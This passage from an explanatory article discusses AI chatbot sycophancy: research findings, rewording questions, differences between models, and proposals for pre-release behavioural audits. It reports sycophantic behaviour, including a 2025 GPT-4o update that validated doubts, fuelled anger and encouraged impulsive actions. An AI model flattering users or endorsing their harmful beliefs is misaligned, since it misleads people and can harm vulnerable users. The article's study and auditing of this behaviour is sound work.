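In the *Nature* experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, warm models did worst with vulnerable users, which is another reason for caution. But a chatbot can comfort people without endorsing everything they believe or did, and Huang and colleagues do not count empathy alone as sycophancy in their scoring. It is harder to say what the chatbot should do if Nora is upset and asks straight away for its opinion of the missed wedding. Dubois and colleagues suggest exempting contexts where people explicitly want reassurance, but those people may be the ones who most need a second opinion.

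### What developers can do

Rewording a question is easy, but Nora has to remember to do it while she is upset. A developer can build this step into the product, so that it helps people who have never heard of sycophancy. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could change what a user meant, particularly on sensitive subjects. For instance, turning "I'm convinced my partner is following me" into a general question about whether partners follow people would lose the most important fact, that the user believes it is happening to them.

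Changing the model can also matter as much as rewording the question. In the same study, the odds of a reply scoring above any given level were about 79% lower for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. That is close to the reduction from the best rewriting method, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate analyses. Developers can also retrain a model to be less sycophantic, as Anthropic did with Claude, but users then have to trust the company's account of the result.

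### Audits before release

Cheng and colleagues have therefore proposed behavioural audits to test models for sycophancy before release, Scientific American reported. An auditor can put thousands of cases to a model and see a pattern that Nora can't see in one conversation. Audits could also catch faults like the one OpenAI acknowledged in 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made it overly sycophantic and able to validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

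Testing many models for sycophancy is practical. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. In their experiment, the chatbot tended to do less to draw people away from their initial leanings on tasks where its first reply was more supportive. This gives some reason to think that testing first replies can help show how chatbots affect people.

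The main difficulty is agreeing on what to measure. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers, companies and policymakers use "sycophancy" for different behaviours, from accepting false claims to withholding criticism. A company's chatbot could pass a test of whether it accepts false claims and still always take the user's side in a quarrel.

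Scoring is also unreliable. In *Sweet Talkers*, human and AI scorers sometimes differed by 50 percentage points on how often a model accepted the user's framing. A test that uses only one neutral wording can miss models that agree too readily when someone pleads for reassurance.

These are good reasons not to base a legal limit on one score, but they don't rule out audits. An auditor could publish separate results for several kinds of sycophancy, test the consumer app as well as the developer version, and vary the wording of each case. The cases should include both sides of the same quarrel and many users who did nothing wrong. Developers update chatbots often, so the auditor would need to repeat the tests after release.
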